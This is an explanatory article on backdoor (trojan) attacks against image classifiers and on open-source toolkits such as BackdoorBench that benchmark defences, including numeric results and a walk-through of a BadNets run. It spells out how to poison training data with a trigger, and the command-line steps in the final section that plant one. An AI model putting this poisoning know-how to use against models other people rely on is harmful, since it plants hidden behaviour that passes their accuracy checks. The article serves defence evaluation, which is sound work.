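# Open-source toolkits for testing backdoor attacks and defences in deep learning

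## What is a backdoor, and how is a defence against one tested?

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network during training. The network works normally except on inputs that contain a trigger, a particular feature the attacker chose in advance. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes an early example, a classifier for American traffic signs. Its accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a classifier without a backdoor, but it classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a yellow square the size of a Post-it note.

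A person who downloads such a model, or pays an outside firm to train it, can check its accuracy on their own test images. The model will pass because those images do not contain the trigger. Researchers have proposed many defences. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, analysed 183 defence papers from 2018 to 2025 and found that their experimental set-ups differed widely.

Since about 2020, several groups have written toolkits, which are shared code libraries that re-implement many attacks and defences behind common interfaces. A user can then run one against another under the same conditions. TrojanZoo, BackdoorBench and BackdoorBox are toolkits for image classifiers. BackdoorBench is also a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tests together with the results obtained on it.

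### One attack, with numbers

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each is a colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels, in one of ten classes such as airplane, bird and frog. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained PreAct-ResNet18, a common image network of moderate size, on the unmodified training images, and it classified 93.90% of the test images correctly.

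To plant a BadNets backdoor in the same network, the attacker picks 2,500 of the 50,000 training images (5%), pastes a white 3 × 3 square into the bottom-right corner of each, and changes their labels to class 0, airplane. The square covers nine of an image's 1,024 pixels. The network, trained in the ordinary way on all 50,000 images, learns the ten classes and also learns to label images with a white square in that corner as airplanes.

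Two measurements follow. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, untriggered test images that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target class, the label that the attacker wants. The *Supplementary Material* of *BackdoorBench* (2022) gives both for five poisoning rates, the poisoning rate being the share of training examples that the attacker has altered:

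| Poisoning rate | Images altered | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 93.61% | 1.23% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 93.76% | 50.06% |
| 1% | 500 | 93.14% | 74.73% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 92.64% | 88.74% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 91.32% | 95.03% |

At a 5% poisoning rate, the backdoor lowers clean accuracy by 1.26 points, too little to alarm a buyer who has no backdoor-free copy of the model for comparison. The thresholds in the table vary between experiments, though. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) reproduced BadNets on CIFAR-10 and found that about 75 altered images were enough for a very effective backdoor, whereas BackdoorBench's attack succeeded only about half the time with 250. They used a different residual network and a black-and-white pattern instead of a white square.

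In symbols, let the clean training set be $D = \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}$, where $x_i$ is an image and $y_i$ its label. The attacker chooses a trigger function $T$, which takes an image and returns it with the trigger applied, a target label $y_t$, and a set $I$ of $M$ images to alter. The poisoned training set is

$$\hat{D} = \{(T(x_i),\, y_t) : i \in I\} \,\cup\, \{(x_i,\, y_i) : i \notin I\}, \qquad \epsilon = \frac{M}{N},$$

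with $\epsilon$ the poisoning rate. Here the altered images replace their originals. Gu and colleagues did it differently in 2017: they worked on handwritten digits and traffic signs, and they added the altered copies to the training set while keeping the originals. Adding 2,500 copies to 50,000 images gives a set in which 4.8% of the examples carry the trigger, so even "5%" needs a convention.

### Why some test images do not count

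The CIFAR-10 test set contains 1,000 airplanes. If a network sees an airplane with a white square on it and answers "airplane", it has given the right answer, and no backdoor is needed to explain it. Turner and colleagues therefore define attack success only over images from other classes:

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\big[f(T(x)) = y_t \;\big|\; y \neq y_t\big],$$

where $f$ is the trained network. For the 5% model above, 88.74% means about 7,987 of the 9,000 test images that are not airplanes.

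Including the airplanes would raise that figure by only about one point, but it would distort low rates much more. A network that was never poisoned would score 9 or 10% just for recognising airplanes, and a defence that cut the true rate to 1.5% would appear to have left about 11%. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) states the exclusion explicitly. Other definitions omit it, so a reader has to check the code to see whether images from the target class were counted. For example, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) defines attack success as the probability that a triggered input receives the target label.

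### Kinds of attack

A threat model is the set of assumptions about what the attacker and the defender know and control. In a data-poisoning attack, the attacker alters only the training data, and the victim trains the model. Chen and colleagues' Blended attack mixes a faint, fixed picture into the whole image. Their attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data, but achieved a success rate above 90% with about 50 poisoned samples among some 600,000 photographs of faces. The toolkits also classify BadNets as data poisoning because altering the data is enough to carry it out, although Gu and colleagues allowed their attacker to change anything in the training procedure.

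In a training-controlled attack, the attacker also trains the model before handing it over, so they can optimise the trigger and the network's weights together. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) describes one such attack, Input-Aware, which trains a second network, the generator, to produce a different trigger for every image.

WaNet is harder to classify. Its trigger is a slight, smooth warping of the whole image that people rarely notice. Li, Ya and colleagues (2023), in *BackdoorBox*, list it among the attacks that only poison data, while BackdoorBench lists it as training-controlled. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, noticed that networks trained on warped images tended to learn stray pixel artefacts instead of the warp. BackdoorBench's version therefore has the attacker steer the training so that only the intended warp activates the backdoor. As a result,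 two experiments labelled "WaNet" may assume attackers of different strength. Li and colleagues also describe a third kind of attacker, who edits a finished model by flipping bits or inserting a module, but their toolkit implemented no such attack.

Attacks also differ in how they treat labels. BadNets and Blended are dirty-label attacks, which give poisoned images the wrong label. For example, a frog with a white square is labelled "airplane", a mistake anyone who looks at the picture can see. Turner and colleagues hid 100 such images among 50,000, ranked the training set by how badly a small trusted classifier fitted each label, and found about 20 of the poisoned images among the 300 worst. A clean-label attack leaves every label correct. Pasting the trigger only on real airplanes fails because the network can recognise an airplane without the square, so training does little to make it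 learn the square. Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack first distorts the airplanes slightly, so that they are hard to classify but still look like airplanes to a person, and then adds the trigger. With 75 such images, it succeeded more than half the time for half of the ten classes.

A clean-label attacker on CIFAR-10 can poison only the 5,000 training images of the target class, so the poisoning rate cannot exceed 10%. At that rate, the network relies on the trigger alone and no longer recognises images of the class without it. This probably explains why the label-consistent model in Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, had a clean accuracy of 84.55%. An accuracy of 93.90% would fall to about 84.5% if the model lost one of the ten classes.

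Attacks also differ in whether they use the same trigger for every image. BadNets and Blended apply one fixed pattern throughout. Input-Aware's triggers are sample-specific, meaning that each is made for one image and has no effect on another. WaNet is an intermediate case because it uses a single warping field, but the field changes different pixels in different images. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) classify it as sample-specific in a longer *BackdoorBench* paper.

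### Kinds of defence

A defender can act at four points. Before training, the defender can search the data for poisoned examples and remove them. During training, the defender can modify the procedure to keep the backdoor from forming. After training, the defender can inspect or repair the finished model. At inference, when the model is in use, the defender can reject or clean suspicious inputs. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues surveyed act after training, and 33% act during it.

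What the defender has to work with depends largely on when the defence is applied. A defender who acts before or during training has the poisoned data but does not know which examples the attacker altered. After training, the defender typically has the backdoored model (the victim model) and a small set of clean images; BackdoorBench allows 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. Some inference-stage defences need only black-box access, which is the ability to submit inputs and read outputs.

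Seven defences turn up again and again in the toolkits' experiments. All but one repair a finished model with the help of clean images.

Fine-tuning continues the victim model's training on the small clean set, in the hope that the backdoor fades because nothing in the clean data reinforces it. Fine-pruning assumes that triggered and clean images activate different neurons, so it removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes the network to recover lost accuracy. Neural attention distillation (NAD) first fine-tunes a copy of the victim model to serve as a teacher. It then fine-tunes the victim to make its attention maps more like the teacher's. These maps record where in an image the model's layers respond.

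Neural Cleanse uses optimisation to search for a small pattern that makes the model assign images of other classes to one class. It treats an unusually small pattern as a sign of a backdoor, then retrains the model to label images correctly even when that pattern is present. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) looks for neurons where small, deliberately harmful changes to the weights most easily cause errors on clean images. It prunes those neurons because backdoor neurons have been observed to be more sensitive to such changes than the rest. Implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning (I-BAU) alternates between finding a single input change that fools the model on many clean images and training the model to resist it. Such a change is likely to resemble the trigger, so resisting it should weaken the backdoor.

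Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) is the exception, because its defender receives the poisoned data and trains the model. ABL sets aside the examples whose training error falls fastest in the early epochs, because networks usually learn a trigger sooner than they learn objects. It later trains the model to unlearn those examples.

To test a repair method, an experimenter trains a victim model, measures clean accuracy and attack success, applies the defence and measures both again. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) reports that, for BadNets at 10% poisoning, plain fine-tuning cut attack success from 95.03% to 1.48% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.32% to 89.96%. Fine-tuning was much less effective when Zhu and colleagues applied it to a Blended model, also at 10% poisoning, where attack success fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%. They attribute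 this to the model already fitting the clean images so well that further training on them barely changes the weights. In the same experiments, Neural Cleanse cut attack success from 93.79% to 0.90% for BadNets but left it at 98.98% for Input-Aware, as one would expect, because Neural Cleanse searches for a single trigger pattern and Input-Aware gives every image its own.

### The choices behind one number

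The two papers also disagree about fine-pruning. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, it left an attack success rate of 57.13% in one and 0.84% in the other. The names of the attack, the data and the network evidently do not pin down an experiment. Before a single figure comes out, someone has to choose all of the following:

- the data set, its division into training and test images, and the network architecture;
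- the training recipe, including the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images). Turner and colleagues found that augmentation made a one-corner trigger essentially useless in their attack, until they copied the pattern into all four corners;
- the random seed and the number of repeated runs. When BackdoorBench's developers repeated runs with five seeds, results for Neural Cleanse swung widely, because its search sometimes found the backdoor and sometimes missed it;
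- the attack, and the threat model under which it runs;
- the trigger's pattern, position, size and strength. At 10% poisoning, BackdoorBench's supplement gives an attack success rate of 64.61% for a single white pixel and 97.87% for a 5 × 5 square;
- the target class, and whether all triggered images go to it or each class has its own target;
- the poisoning rate, whether it is a share of the whole training set or of one class, which images carry the trigger, and whether they replace the originals;
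- the trigger at test time, which need not match the one in training. Turner and colleagues trained with a faint pattern and tested with a bold one, and wherever the faint pattern had worked more than 20% of the time, the bold one worked essentially always;
- which test images count towards attack success;
- what the defender holds, and in particular how many clean images;
- the defence's own settings, such as how much clean accuracy a pruning method may sacrifice (BackdoorBench allows a relative drop of 10%);
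- whether to report clean accuracy and attack success side by side or to fold them into a composite such as BackdoorBench's defence effectiveness rating (DER).

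## Why can results from different papers not be compared?

Researchers who propose defences make the choices listed above differently. Abad and colleagues measured these differences by recording what was tested and reported in each of 183 papers from nine leading conferences, four in computer security and five in AI. They then ran 16 defences themselves under common conditions.

### What the papers test

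Most papers test their defence on three data sets, and few use more than six. They typically include one to three types of network, one to five attacks, and five or six earlier defences for comparison, though a few compare their method with no other defence.

The papers' experiments do overlap. CIFAR-10 is the most common data set, ResNets (including PreAct-ResNet18) are the most common networks, and BadNets and Blended are the most common attacks. This overlap makes papers easier to compare, but it also means a defence can look good because it happens to suit small photographs, residual networks and simple triggers. The five most-used attacks and the five most-used baseline defences all date from 2021 or earlier. Results can still conflict despite the overlap, as the two fine-pruning results above show.

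According to the study's conclusion, 73% of the defences are evaluated only on CIFAR-10 or MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits). That cannot be right if most papers use three data sets, because a paper restricted to those two uses at most two. The figure is plausible as the share of papers that use at least one of them alongside other data sets.

About 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack to get past it. The share is about 67% at the security conferences and 55% at the AI conferences. An attack success rate of 5% is much stronger evidence for a defence if the attacker was trying to defeat it, but the figure looks the same in a results table either way.

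Papers also differ in the resources they assume the defender has. Many methods need auxiliary models, which the defender often has to train from scratch. Defences that act before training often need examples of poisoned data, so the defender must already have seen the attack or something like it. Many methods need clean images from the original training set, which someone who downloads a model from a public repository rarely has.

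### What the papers report

Attack success rate is the most common measure, reported in about 65% of papers at AI conferences and about 80% of those at security conferences. Only about 48% and 39%, respectively, report clean accuracy. Some of these omissions are justified, since a method that only detects backdoors can report detection rates instead. For a repair method, though, attack success rate means little without clean accuracy, because a useless network that labels every image "frog" has an attack success rate of zero if the target class is airplane.

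Clean accuracy can also mislead, because it is an average over classes. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) repaired a model that had been backdoored with the Input-Aware attack and trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Attack success fell to 0.05% and overall clean accuracy rose by 0.72 points, but the worst-affected class lost 24 to 26 points of accuracy in each of three repetitions. With 100 equally common classes, a loss of 25 points in one class lowers the average by only 0.25 points.

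Three other measurements are mostly missing:

- Only about 5% of the papeers report running time.
- Nine of the 183 report how stealthy their attacks were. The word has several meanings here. WaNet is hard to see in the image but easy to spot in the network's internal features, while an attack called Adap-Blend is the reverse. A defence that searches the features for anomalies may therefore do well against one "stealthy" attack and badly against the other.
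- Most papers do not discuss what the defence does to a model that has no backdoor, although the share that do has grown over the years. The omission matters because a defender usually does not know whether the model in hand is backdoored.

### Running 16 defences under the same conditions

In their own experiments, Abad and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They left out CIFAR-10, so they did not directly check the figures that most papers publish. They trained three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, which divides an image into patches and processes them as a sequence.

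The attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus. AdvDoor's trigger is a single pattern computed to fool the network on many images, and Narcissus is a clean-label attack. The poisoning rates were 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, with 0% as a control. The literature most often uses 1% and 5%. Every defence ran with the default settings in its official code. The team ran more than 3,000 experiments and kept 2,798 after setting aside runs that timed out and those of two detection methods.

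The attacks themselves varied a great deal before any defence came into play. These are their success rates on undefended networks, averaged over the poisoning rates:

| Attack | MNIST, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1K, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.91% | 97.41% | 98.93% | 79.66% |
| Blended | 100.0% | 51.24% | 99.46% | 84.67% |
| WaNet | 56.41% | 47.87% | 45.5% | 49.01% |
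| AdvDoor | 5.85% | 99.22% | 95.76% | 0.02% |
| Narcissus | 0.07% | 83.96% | 47.19% | 0.72% |

Suppose the Blended attack still succeeds 45% of the time on CIFAR-100 after a defence is applied. The defence has barely reduced the success rate on ResNet-18 but has more than halved it on the vision transformer, because the undefended attack succeeds much more often there. Many papers omit the success rate before the defence, so readers cannot tell how much the defence reduced it.

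AdvDoor and Narcissus barely worked on MNIST or ImageNet-1K, so only three attacks provide a meaningful test of the defences on those data sets. A clean-label attacker can poison only a small share of the training images when a data set has many classes. Even poisoning an entire class alters only 1% of the images in CIFAR-100 and about 0.1% in ImageNet-1K.

### How the ranking changes with the data set

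On MNIST and CIFAR-100, NAD (described above) and proactive defensive backdoor (PDB) gave the best combination of high clean accuracy and low attack success. In PDB, the defender plants their own backdoor during training to suppress the attacker's. On MNIST, PDB kept clean accuracy at about 99% with attack success below 10%.

On ImageNet-1K, a different defence performed best: Metasift, which searches a poisoned training set for a subset of clean examples. It was the only defence to hold attack success to 1% or less while keeping clean accuracy between roughly 66% and 80% on all four networks.

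The table gives averages over attacks and networks at a 5% poisoning rate. The four networks averaged 79.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69.4% on ImageNet-1K with no poisoning and no defence.

| Defence | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | CIFAR-100: attack success | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 61.8% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| PDB | 62.2% | 22.0% | no result | no result |
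| Trap and Replace | 53.3% | 17.9% | 14.4% | 11.0% |
| I-BAU | 38.6% | 25.9% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| Metasift | 12.2% | 47.5% | 71.1% | 0.5% |
| BadExpert | 82.2% | 87.9% | 76.9% | 69.0% |
| Spectral Signatures | 55.0% | 79.6% | 15.5% | 97.7% |

Trap and Replace confines the backdoor to a small part of the network and then replaces that part. BadExpert extracts the backdoor into a separate model and uses it to recognise triggered inputs. Spectral Signatures removes training examples whose internal features are outliers.

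A researcher who tested only on CIFAR-100 would recommend NAD and reject Metasift, which severely reduced clean accuracy on that dataset and still let nearly half of attacks succeed. Testing only on ImageNet-1K would lead the researcher to recommend Metasift instead and reject NAD. PDB has no ImageNet-1K result because it did not finish within the ten-hour limit.

NAD's clean accuracy of 0.1% on ImageNet-1K is what guessing among 1,000 classes would give, so its 50.0% attack success does not mean that the backdoor was half removed. Its attack success was exactly 50.0% at four of the five poisoning rates, including zero, and 42.9% (three sevenths) at the other. Such simple fractions probably come from collapsed networks that give one answer to every image, so that each run scores either 0% or 100% depending on whether that answer is the target class.

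A defence's results also depend on the network it is tested on. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace cut attack success to about 7% on DenseNet-121 while keeping clean accuracy at about 63%, but it left attack success at about 51% on the vision transformer. Most defences were developed on convolutional networks, which may be why many of them did worst on the transformer among the four networks tested on CIFAR-100.

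The averages also hide large differences between attacks. NAD and PDB reduced attack success to 1% or less on CIFAR-100 when the trigger was a patch or an overlay, so their averages of 20.5% and 22.0% must come from much higher rates against other attacks. Narcissus was especially hard to remove. Metasift lowered its success only by reducing clean accuracy to single digits, while Trap and Replace achieved a tolerable compromise of about 22% attack success at 53% clean accuracy.

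A defence that copes with difficult attacks can still fail against easy ones. For example, a method that clusters training examples by their compatibility with one another left BadNets, an easy attack, with a success rate of 93.8%.

Abad and colleagues found a similar pattern in a separate test of detectors, which only have to decide whether a model is backdoored. Neural Cleanse and two newer methods, Unicorn and BAN, detected successful BadNets and AdvDoor attacks on different networks but missed successful Narcissus attacks. The detectors also worked slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other networks. A paper that tests a detector on BadNets and a ResNet, as many do, therefore tests it under favourable conditions.

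### How the ranking changes with the poisoning rate

These are average attack success rates on CIFAR-100 after each defence:

| Defence | 0.5% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | 8.3% | 22.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% |
| Spectral Signatures | 41.4% | 63.5% | 79.6% | 95.3% |
| PDB | 34.3% | 36.7% | 22.0% | 20.7% |
| NAD | 32.0% | 33.2% | 20.5% | 25.0% |
| Trap and Replace | 26.7% | 18.1% | 17.9% | 17.5% |

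PDB is seven points better than Spectral Signatures at 0.5% and almost 75 points better at 20%. A paper that tested at 0.5% and one that tested at 20% could both compare the two defences honestly and still disagree about whether the difference matters. Metasift goes from the lowest attack success in the table at 0.5% to the second highest at 20%. Its clean accuracy of about 12% would disqualify it regardless, but readers would know this only if the paper reported clean accuracy.

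Abad and colleagues conclude that robustness declines as the poisoning rate rises. That holds for Metasift and Spectral Signatures, but attack success after Trap and Replace, PDB and NAD was lower at a poisoning rate of 20% than at 0.5%. A higher rate strengthens the backdoor but may also make it easier for some methods to find, so the highest rate is not necessarily the hardest test.

Clean accuracy can also depend on the poisoning rate. With ABL on CIFAR-100, it fell from 70.0% at a rate of 0.5% to 53.1% at 5% and 17.9% at 20%.

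### What the defences do when there is no backdoor

At a poisoning rate of zero, there is nothing to remove, so any loss of clean accuracy is pure cost. On CIFAR-100, where the undefended networks averaged 79.9%, the averages after each defence were:

| Defence | Clean accuracy, no poison | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| ABL | 79.9% | 0.0 |
| PDB | 71.6% | 8.3 |
| NAD | 68.3% | 11.6 |
| Trap and Replace | 55.3% | 24.6 |
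| I-BAU | 39.6% | 40.3 |
| Metasift | 12.6% | 67.3 |
| AIBD | 3.6% | 76.3 |

AIBD is a recent defence based on similarities between backdoor triggers and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network err. The averages exclude some failed runs, so differences of a few points mean little, but most of the losses here are far larger. If a company applied NAD to every model it downloaded as a precaution, the harmless ones would lose about 12 points of accuracy, far more than the network lost to the BadNets backdoor in the CIFAR-10 example above.

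ABL's results on ImageNet-1K show that testing a defence only with unpoisoned training data is not enough. Its clean accuracy was 69.7% with no poison, but at most 0.2% at each of the four other poisoning rates.

On ImageNet-1K, the control ResNet-18, trained without poison, had a clean accuracy of 57.7%, while the poisoned versions scored between 63.8% and 65.2%. Poison is unlikely to improve accuracy by six or seven points, so the runs probably differed in some other way, and small differences in clean accuracy on this data set deserve little weight.

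### Repeated runs

A single run may not represent a defence's typical performance, even when every setting is the same. Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, using BadNets with 0.5% poisoning on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-18. Clean accuracy was stable under most defences, but attack success fluctuated strongly under more than half.

Most of the variation probably comes from the defences, as it did with Neural Cleanse in BackdoorBench's repeated runs. The attack itself might be erratic at such a low poisoning rate, since BackdoorBench's version succeeded only half the time at 0.5% on CIFAR-10. But BadNets averaged 97.41% on this network over the four poisoning rates, so if each rate counts equally, its success rate at 0.5% was at least about 90%.

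Variation between random seeds makes many published rankings less reliable. If a paper reports only one run per defence, the top method may rank first because of a lucky seed.

### Measuring consistency across data sets

To express how much a defence's results vary with the data set, Abad and colleagues introduced the mean absolute difference score (MADS). Take a defence $d$ and an experiment $e$, meaning a fixed combination of settings, and run it on $K$ data sets. Let $\text{ASR}_{d,e}^{(i)}$ be the attack success rate on data set $i$. The score compares each rate with the mean over the data sets and averages the distances over all $E$ experiments:

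$$\mu_{d,e} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\text{ASR}_{d,e}^{(i)}, \qquad \text{MADS}_d = \frac{1}{E\,K}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big|\text{ASR}_{d,e}^{(i)}-\mu_{d,e}\Big|.$$

For example, if a defence leaves attack success at 10% on MNIST, 40% on CIFAR-100 and 100% on ImageNet-1K, the mean is 50%. The three results are 40, 10 and 50 points from the mean, and the score for that experiment is the average of those distances, 33.3. With three data sets, the worst possible score is 44.4, which occurs when attack success is 0% on two of them and 100% on the third, or 100% on two and 0% on the third.

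Most of the defences varied widely. Only Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB scored close to zero, but none of them is dependable. On ImageNet-1K, Trap and Replace left clean accuracy at about 14% and I-BAU at about 2%. PDB did not finish on ImageNet-1K, so its score is presumably based on the two easier data sets.

This can happen because the formula leaves out clean accuracy, so a defence that destroys every network in the same way gets a good score. A consistent result also gets a good score at any level of attack success, so a defence that left every attack at 100% would score a perfect zero. The score also depends on differences between the attacks themselves. On ResNet-18, undefended BadNets succeeded 99.91%, 97.41% and 79.66% of the time on the three data sets, which gives a score of 8.4 with no defence. MADS can show that a defence is unreliable, but a low value is a good sign only when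 attack success is also low and clean accuracy is high.

### How much weight the experiments can bear

The experiments cover only images and 16 of the survey's 183 defences, or about 9%. One reason for the small number was computing time, as the successful runs alone took more than 170 days. The survey covers papers from nine conferences and no journals.

The default settings are a more serious limitation. Abad and colleagues argue that using them is the only fair and realistic option, because most papers don't explain how to choose settings for an unfamiliar situation. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that using the defaults probably made several defences look worse than they are.

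The argument for using default settings is strong for attack success, because a defender does not have the trigger and so cannot adjust a method until attack success falls. But anyone with a few hundred labelled images can measure clean accuracy. They would see that NAD had reduced the clean accuracy of an ImageNet-1K network to 0.1%, and would try a lower learning rate or fewer training steps before giving up. The collapse shows that NAD's default settings do not transfer to ImageNet-1K, but it does not show that NAD cannot work there.

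This hardly matters for comparability. If a paper tunes its own method but runs competing methods at their default settings, the advantage it reports comes partly from the tuning, and these results suggest that such an advantage could be very large.

### The defender's clean images

Papers usually state how many clean images the defender has but give less attention to where the images come from. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, found that the source differs across published work. ANP, NAD and BackdoorBench used clean images from the victim model's own training data, while fine-pruning and I-BAU used images that the model had not seen.

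To measure the effect, Wei and colleagues used BackdoorBench to train victim models on 95% of the CIFAR-10 training set and kept the other 5% aside. They then gave each defence the same number of clean images from one of several sources:

- seen images, taken from the unaltered part of the victim's training data;
- reserved images, from the 5% kept aside;
- brightness-shifted images, with lighting changes that did not occur in training;
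- synthetic images, made by a generative model;
- external images, which the team selected from ImageNet and shrank to CIFAR-10's size.

Seen images preserved clean accuracy best for every defence. The table shows clean accuracy after repair with four other sources, for a PreAct-ResNet18 with a BadNets backdoor at 10% poisoning:

| Defence | Reserved | Brightness-shifted | Synthetic | External |
|---|---|---|---|---|
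| Fine-tuning | 88.72% | 88.23% | 86.19% | 76.42% |
| FT-SAM | 90.20% | 89.72% | 87.82% | 79.66% |
| FST | 86.53% | 86.31% | 85.04% | 77.55% |
| SAU | 86.79% | 87.58% | 88.50% | 79.87% |
| ANP | 89.03% | 86.91% | 88.44% | 82.74% |
| NPD | 87.85% | 87.58% | 87.30% | 84.33% |

FT-SAM is the sharpness-aware fine-tuning method of Zhu and colleagues. FST fine-tunes the network while pushing its final layer away from the backdoored weights. SAU trains the network to resist altered images that are likely to share features with the trigger. NPD inserts a small layer to filter out the trigger.

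Attack success was 3.23% or lower in every cell, so a comparison based only on attack success would show six good defences and no effect of the images' source. The ranking by clean accuracy, however, changes with the source. FT-SAM is first with reserved images but fourth with external ones, while NPD rises from fourth to first. With synthetic images, SAU is narrowly first. Plain fine-tuning's clean accuracy is 12.3 points lower with external images than with reserved ones, while NPD's is only 3.5 points lower. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each method alters the network. ANP and NPD change few weights, so in their view unsuitable images do less damage.

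The source of the images can also affect whether a repair removes the backdoor. Fine-tuning worked poorly against Blended when it used images the model had seen in training, and better when it used unseen ones. This fits Zhu and colleagues' explanation for their own weak result against Blended, which was that the model already fit the clean images too well to learn from them. That is most likely when the images were part of its training set. Unseen images force larger changes to the network, which can remove the backdoor but also reduce accuracy on clean images. Where seen images already worked well, however, unseen ones sometimes made attack success more variable.

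The damage also depends on the task. With synthetic images, FT-SAM left a BadNets model with 87.82% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 90.08% on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, clean accuracy was 15.39%.

Wei and colleagues propose guided input calibration, which can avoid part of this loss. Before the repair, it slightly alters each auxiliary image so that the victim model classifies it more confidently as its correct class. This raised clean accuracy in all 24 combinations of defence and source in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Clean accuracy rose from 76.42% to 85.06% for fine-tuning with external images, and from 15.39% to 39.62% for FT-SAM on Tiny ImageNet. Attack success also rose in 15 of the 24 combinations, by less than one percentage point each time.

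The number of clean images still varies between papers too. Wei and colleagues followed BackdoorBench in using 5% of the training data. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) describes a repair method that needs less than 0.1%, which would be fewer than 50 images on CIFAR-10.

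## What happens, step by step, in one toolkit run?

A toolkit reduces these discrepancies by making most of the choices once, in shared code. BackdoorBench is a good example because it covers every step from clean images to a public table of results. The example run here trains PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 under a BadNets attack with 10% poisoning, then fine-tunes the model on clean images equal to 5% of the training set.

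The code has five modules. The input module supplies clean images and a network architecture. The attack module turns these into a poisoned dataset and a victim model, and the defence module turns the victim into a repaired model. The evaluation module scores both models, and the analysis module visualises their inner workings. The 2022 version by Wu and colleagues can run an attack alone, a defence alone, or an attack followed by a defence.

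### Preparing the images and the trigger

The user first downloads the code, creates a Python environment and runs two set-up scripts, which install the libraries and create folders for data and results. Even this step can introduce differences between installations. The start page for version 1 of BackdoorBench listed exact library versions, but it gave both 1.11 and 1.10.0 for PyTorch, the main deep-learning library.

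The input module then loads CIFAR-10 and builds the network. Every attack and defence uses the same loading code and the same definition of PreAct-ResNet18, so differences in their results cannot come from slightly different versions of the network. The user can also choose another of the four supported datasets or another network.

BadNets also needs a trigger. The README file of BackdoorBench, the page of instructions that accompanies the code, makes it with a script called `generate_white_square.py`. These options produce the white corner square:

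| Option | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `--image_size` | 32 | Width and height of the picture in pixels |
| `--square_size` | 3 | Width and height of the white square |
| `--distance_to_right` | 0 | Gap between the square and the right edge |
| `--distance_to_bottom` | 0 | Gap between the square and the bottom edge |
| `--output_path` | `./resource/badnet/trigger_image.png` | Where the script saves the picture |

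Changing `--square_size` to 1 gives the much weaker single-pixel attack mentioned earlier, so this one number belongs in any report of the experiment.

Some triggers take far longer to make. SSBA, an attack that hides a short string in each image, needs a separate network to hide the string, and Wu and colleagues trained that network for 140,000 steps. The attack scripts for data-poisoning methods therefore leave out trigger generation, and users can download ready-made files for the triggers that are slow to make.

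### Poisoning the data and training the victim

The script `./attack/badnet.py` plants the backdoor. The README runs it with three options:

- `--yaml_path` points to a configuration file, here `../config/attack/prototype/cifar10.yaml`, which is a plain text file of settings in a format called YAML;
- `--patch_mask_path` points to the trigger picture, here `../resource/badnet/trigger_image.png`;
- `--save_folder_name` names the folder for the results, here `badnet_0_1`.

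The values in the configuration file are defaults, and any option typed on the command line overrides them.

The poisoning rate comes from the defaults unless the user adds another option, because none of these three sets it. The folder name doesn't affect the rate, although `badnet_0_1` looks like a record of a rate of 0.1. Someone who types `badnet_0_05` and changes nothing else will still get the default rate, in a folder with a misleading name.

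The trigger command writes to `./resource` and the attack command reads from `../resource`, but both paths refer to the same folder. The attack script presumably changes to its own folder before it looks for files, so a user who removes the extra dot will probably get an error.

For this run, the script uses the data-poisoning half of the attack module, which has separate functions for generating the trigger, inserting it into images and changing labels. Wu and colleagues explain in the 2024 version that, to add a new attack of this kind, a researcher only has to write a function that takes an image and returns an altered one. The toolkit chooses which images to alter, given the poisoning rate.

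At a 10% poisoning rate, the toolkit alters 5,000 training images, labels them all as class 0 (airplane), and leaves the other 45,000 clean. If it draws the 5,000 at random from the whole training set, about 500 will already be airplanes, so their labels will not change.

The script then trains the network on this dataset. The settings that Wu and colleagues published for CIFAR-10 are:

- stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, with momentum 0.9 and weight decay 0.0005;
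- batches of 128 images, for 100 epochs (passes through the training set), which makes about 39,100 updates to the weights;
- a learning rate that falls along a cosine curve;
- random seed 0.

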